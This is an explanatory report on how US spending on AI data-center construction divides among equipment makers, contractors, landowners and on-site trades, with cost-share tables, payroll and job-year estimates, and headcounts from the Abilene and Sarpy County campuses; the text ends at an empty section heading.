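# How AI data-center construction spending reaches local construction, electrical and real-estate workers

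## How a data center gets built and who is paid along the way

A data center is a building that holds computers for storing, processing and sending digital information. Online banking, video and office software have run from data centers for decades. Since about 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) has driven much of the growth in demand, because training and running AI models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. In October 2026, American data-center construction spending ran at an annual rate of $105.2 billion, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026).

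Part of that money becomes wages for electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, and part goes to contractors, landowners, brokers, title insurers and lawyers. Researchers, builders' associations and local officials disagree about how large those shares are, how much of the money stays near the site, and whether the jobs would have existed anyway. Most of the statistics and research come from the United States.

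### Owners, tenants and contractors

Large cloud and AI companies run their own computing in hyperscale data centers, some of which they build themselves. Meta broke ground on a campus outside Columbus, Ohio, in 2017 and has expanded it since, with Turner Construction leading the work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Overtake Offices in US Construction-Spending Shift* (2026). In a colocation data center, the owner rents space and power to other companies, which bring their own servers. Specialist developers build colocation sites and also whole campuses for a single large tenant, so a hyperscale site may belong to a developer rather than the company using it. One such developer, Vantage Data Centers, started a $15 billion complex on 672 acres in Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to Construction Owners' *Data Center Boom Powers 2026 Construction*.

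The industry measures these sites in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, more often than in square feet. The electricity a site can draw limits how many chips it can run, and sites that draw more power need more wiring and cooling equipment. One megawatt is roughly what 800 American homes use on average, and a gigawatt is 1,000 MW. In July 2026, the trade news site MarketScale reported that Prologis, best known as a warehouse landlord, had filed plans for a three-story data center of 516,000 square feet and 99 MW in San Jose, California.

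Whoever owns the site, the money usually goes down the same chain of contracts. The owner signs with a general contractor, the firm that runs the whole project. The general contractor hires subcontractors for earthmoving, concrete, steel, roofing, electrical work, plumbing and cooling. Subcontractors pay their own workers and, on large jobs, may hire smaller firms. An electrician on a Meta site therefore normally has no contract with Meta and gets a paycheck from an electrical contractor, at a rate that the contractor or a union agreement sets.

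Contractors pay wages every week or two but generally bill once a month for finished work, and owners commonly hold back a small percentage until the end. A subcontractor must therefore cover weeks of payroll before the first payment arrives, and on a billion-dollar site that can be more than a small local firm can afford. In October 2026, 88% of contractors in a monthly survey by the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC) had no data-center contract, according to its chief economist, Anirban Basu, quoted in *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (Obando, 2026). ABC surveys its own members, so the share among all American building firms could be different.

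### From land option to operation

**Land and permission.** A build starts when the developer or technology company pays a landowner for an option, which is the right to buy the land at a set price within a set time. Brokers and lawyers earn their first money from the project at this stage. If the zoning rules do not allow a data center on the land, the developer asks the city or county to change them, and pays lawyers and engineers to prepare the application and defend it at public hearings. Permission is not always given. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a moratorium on data centers in 2026. *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center* (Obando, 2026) reported that a $74.5 million research and education facility for Empire AI was exempt, and that the general contractor Gilbane broke ground on it in November. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson,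 2026) reported that sixteen projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026. When a project is cancelled at this stage, the landowner normally keeps the option fee, and the building trades get nothing.

The developer also needs an agreement with the electric utility on how many megawatts it will get and by what date. The developer typically pays for the utility's engineering studies and some or all of the new equipment, and the utility or its contractors build the substation and lines. Electrical workers earn wages from this work too, but it is hard to find in the statistics because the Census Bureau counts substations and transmission lines as power construction, not data center construction. Private power construction ran at an annual rate of $171.7 billion in September 2026, 12.1% above a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026*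 (2026), which does not show how much of that serves data centers.

**Site clearing.** By now the owner has signed with a general contractor, which hires an earthmoving subcontractor. Operating engineers, who run excavators, graders and cranes, level the ground. Truck drivers haul soil and gravel, and other crews lay drains, water pipes and access roads.

The **shell** is the floor, frame, walls and roof, without the equipment inside. A large site needs hundreds of thousands of square feet of concrete slab and as much roofing, according to Construction Executive, a trade magazine. Concrete crews, ironworkers and roofers do most of this work, and the shell is similar to a big warehouse's.

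**Electrical and mechanical fit-out** adds the power and cooling equipment that distinguishes a data center from a warehouse. Electrical contractors install the transformers, which lower the voltage, the switchgear, which routes and cuts the current, and the backup generators and batteries. Their crews then run miles of conduit, the piping that protects cable, and pull the cable through it. Electrical systems make up about half of construction cost, more than any other part of the building. Mechanical contractors install the cooling, and plumbers and pipefitters do the pipework. Much of the money at this stage goes to equipment manufacturers rather than to people working on the site. Owners often order generators and transformers themselves to secure a place in the manufacturers' queue, so some of this money never passes through the contractors.

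**Testing.** Before any customer's data enters the building, engineers cut the outside power to see whether the generators start, and they use banks of heaters to imitate the heat of servers. The owner often pays an independent firm to direct these tests, while electricians and pipefitters stay on to fix what fails. The technology company, or each tenant in a colocation building, then buys and installs the servers.

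**Operation.** Once the site is running, the owner pays the utility, the firms that maintain the equipment, and a permanent staff far smaller than the construction crew. On a campus, the stages overlap. Crews may pour concrete for one building while another is already in use, so tradespeople can stay for years.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for AI data-center spending in 2026 range from about $60 billion to more than $700 billion. Most of the gap comes from what each total includes and when it counts the spending.

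The measure closest to the building trades is construction spending, which the Census Bureau publishes every month. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Spending* defines it as the value of work that contractors put in place during a period, no matter when the project began or when the owner paid. It covers labor, materials, the contractor's profit, architects' and engineers' fees, and interest and taxes during construction. It includes emergency backup power but excludes land and "racks or servers in data centers". It also excludes maintenance and repairs, so it does not count the upkeep that electricians do after a site opens.

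That series began at $1.64 billion in January 2014. The Bureau reports annual rates, meaning the value of a month's work, adjusted for the season and multiplied by 12. KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, estimates that spending roughly quadrupled between the arrival of the first frontier large language model (the most advanced kind of text-generating AI system) and May 2026. In Peck's chart, spending on data centers passed spending on traditional offices in April 2025. The steepest climb so far came in the five months to October 2026, when spending rose at least 8% each month. October's annual rate of $105.2 billion equals about $8.8 billion of work a month. Data centers made up more than two-thirds of all private office construction that month, the wider category in which the Bureau places them, up from 11% before the pandemic.

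A figure only a few months old can be badly misleading. *Data Centers*, from the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), another builders' trade association, put the annual rate at $59.3 billion for May 2026, matching the Bureau's early estimate. That was 8.0% of private nonresidential construction, which covers all privately owned construction except housing. By October the share was about 13%. This is the new rate divided by an estimated October total, based on September's private nonresidential total of $790.6 billion and the 1% rise for October in Obando (2026), *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*.

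Part of the jump since May appears to come from revised estimates rather than new work. ABC calculated that data-center spending grew at an annualized 217% from May to September (Obando 2026, *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*), or about 47% over the four months. September's rate was about $97 billion, which puts May's near $66 billion, so the Bureau had evidently raised its May estimate by around a tenth by then. Revisions probably also explain why Bloomberg Law, writing in March 2026, said data-center spending overtook office spending at the end of 2025, not in April.

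Prices account for another part of the growth, because the Bureau does not adjust the series for inflation. Copper wire cost 17.9% more than a year earlier and steel mill products 22.5% more, according to ConstructConnect's *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly* (2026). Some of the extra spending therefore bought the same materials at higher prices, without adding hours of work. But price rises of that size cannot explain spending nearly doubling in a year. The series had also risen for eleven months in a row by October, longer than the up to eight months the Bureau says a single category may need to establish a trend.

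Data centers remain a small part of American construction, at about 4.5% of the $2,186 billion annual rate of public and private spending in September. Private spending on factories was still $167 billion after a steep fall.

ConstructConnect, which sells information about building projects to contractors, instead counts construction starts. A start is the full value of a project, entered in the month when it breaks ground. ConstructConnect recorded $81.5 billion of data-center starts in the first half of 2026, against $72.5 billion in all of 2025. Going by the Census rates, contractors put perhaps $30 billion of data-center work in place in the same six months. If a $10 billion campus breaks ground in January and takes thirty months to build at an even pace, ConstructConnect adds $10 billion to January and nothing afterwards. In the Census series, the same campus adds about $333 million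 of work each month, or $4 billion to the annual rate, for all thirty months.

*March 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) reported two projects of $10 billion each in January 2026. *August 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes, 2026) later put that month's starts at $25.5 billion. Starts were $22.3 billion in June and fell to $2.7 billion in July. Most of the country's data-center workers kept their jobs in July, because crews on the January and June projects were only beginning. Starts are a fairly good guide to how much work is coming but a poor guide to how many people are working in a given month. ConstructConnect's reports confusingly call starts "spending."

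Plans are even weaker evidence. ConstructConnect was tracking 85 projects worth $78.7 billion that were due to begin between August and December 2026, but Guckes and Bell (2026) warned in *September 2026 Data Center Report* that none was certain to break ground. Announcements by governors and technology companies are usually plans too.

The largest totals are for capital expenditure, which covers all spending on long-lived assets, including chips and servers as well as buildings. According to KPMG, the hyperscale companies were on track to raise theirs from roughly $400 billion a year to $725 billion, about seven times the October construction rate. Some of the difference is spending outside the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, assumes that about 70% of these companies' capital expenditure is in the United States, which would leave some $500 billion,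 still nearly five times what the Census Bureau counts as construction. Computing hardware accounts for most of the remaining difference, and the makers of chips and servers are seldom near the building site.

The two measures also differ when a developer such as Vantage builds a campus and leases it out. The Census series includes the building work, but the construction cost may be on the developer's books instead of the technology company's. Subtracting the Census total from technology companies' spending therefore does not give an accurate figure for spending on computers. The Census series is the better starting point for estimating what reaches builders and electricians, though it also includes a great deal of equipment made in factories far from the site.

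## How a data-center budget divides between equipment, labor and land

An AI data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip for each gigawatt of computers it holds, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its regularly updated database of large sites. Servers and network hardware account for $26 billion. The other $12 billion is the facility cost, which covers the land, the building, the power and cooling systems and the grid connection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a higher total a year earlier of $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

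Most of the drop probably comes from a change in Epoch AI's cost model, which now assumes a 1 GW site full of Nvidia's GB200 servers instead of a 100 MW site with an older type of server. Data centers did not become cheaper over that period, and building prices rose. Turner & Townsend, a project-management company that keeps an index of data-center costs, found that American construction costs rose 13% in 2026, about three times the average yearly rise of the past decade, according to International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026).

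Other estimates of the total vary widely. In autumn 2025, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had told investors $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure reflected future, more expensive chips. If so, construction explains little of the gap.

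Bernstein estimates that the graphics processors that do most AI computing account for 39% of a data center's total budget, and networking for 13%. Nvidia's gross profit alone is about 29% of the budget, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, which is nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the land, the building and all its power and cooling equipment.

Companies often announce a site's total power, including cooling and lighting, but the $38 billion is for a site whose computers alone draw a gigawatt. Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.2 times the computers' power at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times at most others. A campus that draws 1 GW in total therefore holds roughly 710 to 830 MW of computers and costs closer to $30 billion.

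### Land, shell, power and cooling

The *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026), from the commercial real-estate services firm Cushman & Wakefield, estimates facility costs across the United States and Canada. A new site on undeveloped land costs $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW without the chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt, or $12 million per MW, is toward the lower end of that range. Gigawatt campuses probably belong there because their developers buy in bulk and often build where land is cheap.

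Power infrastructure accounts for 21% of the cost in Cushman & Wakefield's guide, the shell and sitework 17%, contingency 16% and land 7%. Contingency is money the developer sets aside in case something goes wrong or a price rises, and it can go to a manufacturer or to a crew working overtime. Cooling, interior work, design and fees presumably make up most of the remaining 39%.

On a $12 billion facility, a 7% share for land would be $840 million, nearly all of which would go to the sellers. The share is probably lower on a remote campus, though land with an existing power connection costs far more than land without one.

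Turner & Townsend divides the cost differently. It collects figures from real projects and is majority-owned by CBRE, a competitor of Cushman & Wakefield. Its *Data centre construction cost trends* attributes 54% of the cost of air-cooled American data centers to electrical systems, 22% to mechanical systems (mainly cooling), 14% to the shell and architectural work, and 10% to the general contractor's fees and site overheads. Buildings for the densest AI chips usually use liquid cooling. In those, electrical systems account for 48%, mechanical systems 33%, the shell 9%, and the general contractor 10%.

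Liquid-cooled buildings cost 7% to 10% more than air-cooled ones with the same computing capacity. For every $100 an owner spends on an air-cooled building, the liquid-cooled equivalent costs about $108. Mechanical systems rise from $22 to about $36, the shell falls from $14 to about $10, and electrical systems go from $54 to $52. AI therefore shifts money from concrete and steel toward cooling, while the electrical budget per megawatt stays about the same.

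These percentages cover only part of a facility's cost. Turner & Townsend's *Methodology* excludes land, utility works, site works and professional fees, so the percentages don't count payments to landowners, earthmoving crews, architects or lawyers. Cushman & Wakefield includes land and sitework, so its shell figure of 17% and Turner & Townsend's 9% to 14% could both be right for the same building.

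In its $12 billion estimate, Epoch AI takes building costs from Turner & Townsend's index, adds the premium for liquid cooling, and prices land with a Cushman & Wakefield average from October 2024. An error in those sources would carry over into the estimate, so it is not an independent check on either firm.

Cushman & Wakefield's average cost per megawatt rose 21% between its late-2024 and August 2026 guides, or about 12% a year, which is close to Turner & Townsend's 13%. Cushman & Wakefield attributes the increase to supply shortages, component prices, land and skilled workers' wages, according to IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026). Workers have gained something from the increase, but some equipment prices have also risen sharply. Between December 2021 and early 2026, prices rose 60% for switchgear, 33% for generators and motors, and 29% for transformers.

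The average new data-center project that ConstructConnect tracks reached $1 billion in mid-2026, up from $438 million a year earlier, while its floor area grew only 9.2%. Denser wiring and cooling could explain part of the difference and would bring more work for the trades, but higher prices alone would not.

### How large is the electrical share?

Estimates of the electrical share of a data center's cost range from about a fifth to 70%. Much of the disagreement arises because sources include different costs in the total.

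In a Construction Executive article, the builders' association ABC gives a figure of roughly 50% of the "pad-ready scope". A pad-ready site has level ground and utilities in place, so foundation work can begin. The scope presumably covers everything from the foundations up and excludes land, earthmoving and the utility's substation. Turner & Townsend counts a similar scope, and its range of 48% to 54% is consistent with ABC's figure.

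The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main electricians' union, gives a higher and wider range in *The DATA CENTER Surge*, with 45% to 70% of the construction budget going to the electrical subcontractor. An older IBEW article, *A 21st Century Goldrush Inside the Race to Store the World’s Data*, attributes that range to two executives: Paul Mella, then head of the electrical contractor Dynalectric D.C., and Ron Rockwood, president of Sabey Data Centers, a developer that one of the union's pension plans partly owns. Both men know the business well, but their range is an estimate and predates the AI boom.

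The union's figure also describes a payment to a firm, while Turner & Townsend's describes a type of cost. If the electrical subcontractor buys the generators and switchgear, its contract includes their price. If the owner buys them directly, the contract covers only installation and smaller materials such as conduit and cable. An electrical subcontract could therefore be worth 60% of a building's cost in the first case and 30% in the second, with the same electricians working the same hours. Mella and Rockwood said the share varies with the design, and who buys the equipment is probably another reason for the wide range.

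At the low end of the estimates, Electrical Wholesaling's *Data Centers More Power to Them* puts electrical products and installation at about 10% of the total cost of an average construction project and more than twice that share in a data center. Cushman & Wakefield's similar figure, 21% for power infrastructure, is hard to compare with this one because its total includes land and contingency and the category may leave out much of the wiring inside the building.

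The electrical share of a data center's budget depends on which costs the total includes. For a 1 GW site, suppose that $11 billion of the $12 billion facility cost pays for the building and its equipment, and that electrical systems take 48% of this amount, or about $5.3 billion. That is 44% of the facility cost, which also covers land and utility works, but only 14% of the $38 billion total with computers. A politician who applies "half goes to electrical work" to a company's announced investment, computers included, would overstate the electrical budget by a factor of three or four.

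### Equipment and installation

Most of that $5.3 billion does not go to electricians' wages, because Turner & Townsend's electrical and mechanical shares include the equipment itself. Factories, often in other countries, make the transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers, and site crews start work on them only after delivery.

Labor's share of the cost varies by task. Riggers lift a backup generator onto its concrete base, electricians connect it to the switchgear and control wiring, and technicians test it, but the generator costs far more than their labor. For conduit, the steel pipe costs little compared with the labor of measuring, bending, hanging and joining it. A budget dominated by large machines therefore supports fewer workers per dollar than one dominated by pipe and wire.

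KPMG Ireland's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) separates some of the equipment from the building work. In its European sample, the general contractor's part of the job cost between $6.7 million per MW in Spain and $8.5 million in the United Kingdom. Equipment that the owner buys and the contractor installs added $3.5 million per MW in Spain and up to $3.8 million in the Nordic countries. In Spain, this equipment was about a third of the combined cost. The full equipment share must be higher, because the general contractor's figure also includes materials and some machinery. The study covers conventional cloud buildings but not AI sites, which tend to have more expensive power and cooling systems.

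Building costs seem to depend more on local conditions than equipment costs do. In the same figures, building costs were 26% higher in the most expensive European country than in the cheapest, while equipment costs were only 8% higher. KPMG attributes the narrow gap in equipment costs to international supply chains and manufacturers' uniform pricing, and names labor costs among the reasons building costs differ so much. The same data center may have a larger payroll in a high-wage county, but the generator maker receives about the same amount wherever the site is.

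Bernstein's numbers give a rough upper limit on installation labor's share of the mechanical and electrical budget at an AI site. Generators and turbines take about 6% of the total budget, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling equipment 4%. Together these come to 19% of the $35 billion budget per gigawatt, or nearly $6.7 billion. Mechanical and electrical systems as a whole take close to a third of the total budget, which leaves about 14% for switchgear, cable, pipe, subcontractors' profits and installation labor. Labor therefore cannot be more than about two-fifths of the mechanical and electrical budget, and it is probably well below that.

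*The Importance of Project Buffering & Timing in Data Center Construction*, a guest article by Zech Connell from about 2020, gives labor a far bigger share. It reports that mechanical and electrical equipment and its installation take 82% to 85% of the initial investment on some major sites. Citing the American Society of Professional Estimators, it attributes only 25% of this amount to buying the equipment and 75% to skilled labor on site. On-site labor would then be more than 60% of the entire initial investment.

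A 60% labor share is hard to believe for an AI data center, because Bernstein's four equipment categories alone come to about 45% of what it allows for physical infrastructure. Connell worked for ProLift Rigging, which stores and installs heavy equipment and sells its services as a way to avoid paying idle crews, so his firm benefits when owners worry about labor costs. His estimate that a site with 500 skilled tradespeople might spend over $60,000 an hour on them is more plausible. That is about $120 per person, which presumably includes benefits, insurance and the contractor's overhead, so a worker's hourly wage would be much lower.

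Long waits for equipment also create a delay between the spending and the wages. According to Cushman & Wakefield, generators take 60 to 100 weeks to arrive and some transformers take 68 to 113 weeks. An owner may have committed hundreds of millions of dollars to manufacturers before the first electrician starts work.

### Work that moves off the site

Even some installation work happens off site. Contractors and manufacturers increasingly assemble parts of a data center elsewhere and truck them in, mainly to save time. Rosendin Electric, a large electrical contractor, finished a 32 MW project in six months, from first digging to final tests, with crews working three shifts at the busiest point, according to the older IBEW article.

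Some of this work moves to a contractor's own workshop. Dynalectric uses a complete computer model of the building to bend most of its conduit off site, so electricians on the floor receive pieces cut and bent to fit. Rockwood expected this to lower construction costs without lowering labor costs. The electrical firm Power Solutions built a 100,000-square-foot workshop in Frederick, Maryland, for data centers across the river in Virginia, and employed 120 members of the local union there. Their pay comes from Virginia projects, but they work and do much of their spending in Maryland.

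Factory-built modules go further, because factory workers mount the switchgear, batteries and controls in a steel frame and do most of the wiring and testing there. The site crew lifts the frame into position, connects power at each end and repeats the final tests. According to Procore, a construction-software company, the developer QTS divides its electrical and cooling systems into standard 1.5 MW blocks for buildings of up to 72 MW. A 72 MW building would need 48 blocks. Procore also reports that pretested modules greatly reduce the skilled labor needed for installation.

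Rockwood and Procore reach different conclusions partly because they describe different arrangements. When an electrical contractor bends conduit in its own workshop, electricians still do the work. When a manufacturer wires a power module, its factory workers do the wiring, possibly in another state or country and on another pay scale, and the owner records the cost as equipment. The labor share of a data center's budget can therefore fall even if the total hours worked hardly change.

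No public figures show how many hours have moved in this way. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* estimated that better design and construction could save 10% to 20% of a data center's capital cost. On a $12 billion facility, that would be $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. This is about as much as the on-site wages in the example below, though not all of the saving would come from labor.

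### From $38 billion to a site payroll

By Epoch AI's figures, a campus with 1 GW of computers costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and network hardware and $12 billion is for the facility. If land and the utility connection take $1 billion of the facility cost, $11 billion remains for the building and its equipment. That is close to what Turner & Townsend's 2025 prices imply. Building in Atlanta, Phoenix or Columbus cost $9.8 to $9.9 per watt, and the premium for liquid cooling raises that to between $10.5 and $10.9, or about $10.5 billion to $10.9 billion per gigawatt.

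The $11 billion can then be divided using Turner & Townsend's shares for a liquid-cooled building, with a low and a high labor share assumed for each part. For electrical and mechanical work, the labor shares are 15% and 30% each. The 30% is a generous reading of Bernstein's figures, because the remainder that covers labor must also cover switchgear, cable, pipe and profit. The 15% represents a site with many factory-built modules and expensive equipment. Shell work needs more labor per dollar, so its shares are 30% and 40%. For the general contractor's part, the shares going to supervisors and other on-site staff are 20% and 40%. All eight shares are assumptions, because no reliable published split exists.

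| Part of the building | Cost | Labor cost, low case | Labor cost, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | $5.28 billion | $0.79 billion (15%) | $1.58 billion (30%) |
| Mechanical | $3.63 billion | $0.54 billion (15%) | $1.09 billion (30%) |
| Shell | $0.99 billion | $0.30 billion (30%) | $0.40 billion (40%) |
| General contractor | $1.10 billion | $0.22 billion (20%) | $0.44 billion (40%) |
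| Total | $11.00 billion | $1.85 billion (17%) | $3.51 billion (32%) |

Labor cost includes wages, health insurance, pension contributions, payroll taxes and accident insurance. If wages are 70% of labor cost, which is also an assumption, workers on the site receive $1.3 billion in the low case and $2.5 billion in the high case, before income tax. That is 3% to 7% of the $38 billion, or 11% to 20% of the facility cost. Electrical crews' wages are $0.55 billion to $1.1 billion of the $5.3 billion electrical budget. Their employers' profit is separate and depends on how each contract handles equipment.

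The wage estimate depends most on the labor share of electrical and mechanical work. Each five percentage points added to that share raises wages by about $310 million. If a quarter of the electrical and mechanical hours in the high case moved to workshops and factories, site wages would fall from $2.5 billion to about $2 billion, and the other half a billion dollars would go to people elsewhere. Defining 1 GW as the campus's total power draw, instead of the power of its computers alone, has a comparable effect. It lowers wages to between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion in the low case and between $1.8 billion and $2 billion in the high case.

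The estimate also depends on assumptions that are harder to judge. Applying Turner & Townsend's 13% rise for 2026 to the whole $11 billion would add about 13% to payroll, but only if wages and hours together rose as fast as equipment prices. If manufacturers took most of the increase, payroll would hardly change and labor's share would shrink. Building costs also vary by location. Silicon Valley's were $13.3 per watt in 2025, more than a third higher than Atlanta's, probably in part because of high pay for skilled trades.

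The example also leaves out some wages that a data center generates. Turner & Townsend's figures exclude some or all of the wages of surveyors, engineers, earthmoving crews, the line workers who build the grid connection and the crews who build new power plants. The utility Entergy planned three gas plants, costing $3.2 billion, for Meta's campus in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, according to IBEW. That money is not part of the data center's construction budget. Electricians also return after a site opens. The head of the union's Atlanta local described members replacing outdated chillers and servers in a campus's first building while others were still equipping its fourth.

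The payroll gives only a rough estimate of the number of workers. *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* (Paoli, 2025) reported that some people on data-center projects were making six-figure salaries, so $100,000 is a reasonable round number for a year of full-time work with overtime, though probably high for laborers and apprentices. At that rate, the 1 GW campus would support about 13,000 job-years (one job-year is one person working full time for a year) in the low case and 25,000 in the high case, or 13 to 25 for each megawatt of computers. If the campus took three years to build, the average workforce would be about 4,300 to 8,200 people.

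## Counting construction jobs: peak headcount, job-years and permanent posts

Job-years, the unit of the payroll estimate above, measure how much work a project provides. Developers and governors seldom announce them, and usually give either the peak headcount, which is the largest number of workers on site at any one time, or the number of permanent posts, which are the jobs that remain once the data center is running. One project can therefore have several correct figures for "jobs".

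Suppose a data center takes two years to build, with 2,000 workers on site in the busiest months and 1,100 on average. That is 2,200 job-years. Once the site opens, the owner employs 150 people. A press release could cite 2,000, 2,200 or 150 jobs. It could also add the peak headcount to the permanent posts and cite 2,150, which mixes jobs that last a few months with jobs that may last for decades.

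Turnover makes the number of people who work on the site at some point higher still. Quartz (2026) cites research on boomtowns in the American West, where turnover among construction workers reached 100% to 200% a year. At 100% turnover, the contractors in the example would hire about 2,200 replacements on top of the 2,000 people they needed to reach the peak, so about 4,200 people would work on the site, many of them briefly.

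*How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) found that company announcements often combine temporary and permanent jobs. Others are vague about one kind. When Google announced a $1.5 billion expansion in Jackson County, Alabama, in June 2026, it promised over 1,000 contract jobs but gave no number for permanent jobs from the expansion, mentioning only the hundreds of jobs the campus already supported.

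### How the workforce rises and falls

Peak headcount is a poor guide to how long the work lasts, because each trade is on site for only part of the build. The table spreads the 2,200 job-years over 24 months. The monthly numbers are made up to fit the example, but the order of work is typical.

| Months | Main work | Workers on site | Job-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Earthmoving, drains, foundations | 400 | 133 |
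| 5–9 | Steel, walls and roof | 900 | 375 |
| 10–12 | Fit-out of the first halls | 1,600 | 400 |
| 13–16 | Electrical and mechanical fit-out everywhere | 2,000 | 667 |
| 17–20 | Fit-out of the last halls, first tests | 1,300 | 433 |
| 21–24 | Testing and repairs | 575 | 192 |

Electricians work 30% to 40% of the hours on a data-center project, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the example, that would be 660 to 880 job-years, most of them between months 10 and 20. An electrician who arrived in month 10 and left at the end of month 20 would get eleven months of work from a two-year project.

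Wall crews can finish much sooner. Each building on the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, used roughly 672 factory-made wall panels, and workers installed 15 to 20 a day. At that pace, one building's walls take 34 to 45 working days. The crew then needs work on another building, there or elsewhere.

Factory assembly also shortens the busiest stage. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that electrical and mechanical fit-out takes about 5.5 months in a conventionally built hall and about 2.5 months when the power equipment arrives in finished modules. The peak in headcount may come earlier and end sooner, and fewer of the hours go to on-site workers.

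The difference between average and peak headcount also matters to the local labor market. In *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People*, YazdanPanah (2026) modeled a 64 MW hyperscale building in a typical Midwestern area for Chmura, a labor-market data firm. At the construction average of about 300 workers, only structural ironworkers and mechanical insulation workers fell short of the benchmark of 50 potential candidates per opening. At the peak of 750, the area came under strain in ten occupations, including electricians, pipefitters, sheet-metal workers and millwrights. A county that plans around the average could therefore run short of workers at the peak.

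### Published ratios of workers to megawatts

Planners often know only a project's size in megawatts, so they estimate its jobs by multiplying that size by a standard ratio. The best-known ratio comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* uses about 5 job-years of on-site work per megawatt of new data-center capacity, plus 6 per megawatt of new power generation.

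CSIS set its ratio of 5 job-years per megawatt in advance rather than counting workers. Its appendix calls the ratio an "envelope", which the researchers divided among ten groups of trades using federal data on who works in nonresidential building. Electricians account for about 1,800 hours per megawatt, or 0.9 of a job-year. That is 18% of the total, well below the 30% to 40% that Bontigui and colleagues give. CSIS used the ratio to estimate that the United States could need about 140,000 more skilled tradespeople by 2030, so if 5 is too low, the national estimate probably is too.

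YazdanPanah cites a very different measure, a peak of 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt, and attributes it to a recent workforce study. The footnote points to a press release about how many workers the whole construction industry needs. This looks like a misplaced reference, so it is hard to check how the range was calculated. The range also conflicts with the model in the same article. For a 64 MW building, it gives 45 to 128 workers at peak, while the model has 750, or almost 12 per megawatt.

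The model's total is 1.1 million hours of work over 20 months, or about 530 job-years (8 per megawatt). YazdanPanah took the hours from published benchmarks for a 60 MW building and calls the total a planning-level estimate. It is more detailed than CSIS's ratio, but neither is a record from a real site.

The low range could still be right for a campus that a developer builds slowly. Suppose each building in the two-year example has 200 MW, which works out to 11 job-years per megawatt, and the developer wants four of them. If all four go up together, the peak is 8,000 workers, or 10 per megawatt. If the developer starts one every eight months, the peak is only about 3,500 workers, or 4.3 per megawatt, but the work lasts four years instead of two. With ten buildings, one after another, the peak is 2,000 workers for 2,000 MW, or 1 per megawatt. All three schedules take 11 job-years per megawatt,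 but the peak ratio depends heavily on the schedule, so a ratio from a slow campus is not a reliable guide to the peak at a fast one.

The Maryland Tech Council estimates that a new data center supports one construction job per 275 square feet (Raffetto, 2025, *Jobs Powering Data Center Construction*). At that rate, YazdanPanah's building of about 500,000 square feet would support about 1,800 jobs, more than three times the job-years in the model. The word "supports" often means that a total includes jobs at suppliers and local shops, which could explain some of the difference.

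### Headcounts at Abilene and in Sarpy County

The Stargate campus in Abilene is unusually well documented publicly. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Land clearing began at the end of May 2024, and the eight buildings now hold 824 MW of computers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

Crusoe had over 1,000 construction workers at its Abilene, Texas, data-center site in January 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). By November, it put the number of people coming to the site every day at 7,000, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Construction Owners published an estimate of 6,000, "give or take", in January 2026. Bontigui and colleagues put the peak at over 9,000. Oracle representatives also gave a figure of 9,000, as Hunt, McAfee and Walden reported in *Officials say data centers can boost local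 economies* (2026).

Assuming the workforce changed steadily between these points and stayed at 9,000 from late July until the start of November 2026, the total is about 11,000 job-years, or 13 per megawatt of computing capacity. That is more than two and a half times CSIS's ratio. But some of the work is for an expansion next door. If a third of the workers were on the expansion from February 2026, the ratio for the original eight buildings falls to about 11.

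This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. It may be too high because companies choose which headcounts to publish and may prefer the high ones, and because crews at Abilene also built a gas power plant and a large substation, which CSIS counts separately. It may be too low because people on sites like this commonly work well over 40 hours a week, and someone who works 60 hours a week for a year supplies one and a half job-years. Even if the true figure were a third lower, it would be above 5.

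The peak was also almost twice what the developers had forecast. In 2025, Converge Digest reported that the site would employ at most nearly 5,000 workers and that all eight buildings would be operating by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around November 1, 2026. The expansion accounts for some of the extra workers. The developers may also have hired more people to limit the delay, but no published record shows how many workers each factor added.

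Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, is older and smaller. Meta broke ground there in 2017 and has invested more than $2.5 billion. The site had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and now has more than 300 operations jobs, according to figures published with Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. The figures don't include the campus's power. They also omit the average crew size, so the project's job-years are unknown. An average of 700 workers, which is consistent with the peak of 1,300, would make 1,400 job-years over two years or 3,500 over five.

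### Reconciling the headcount with the budget

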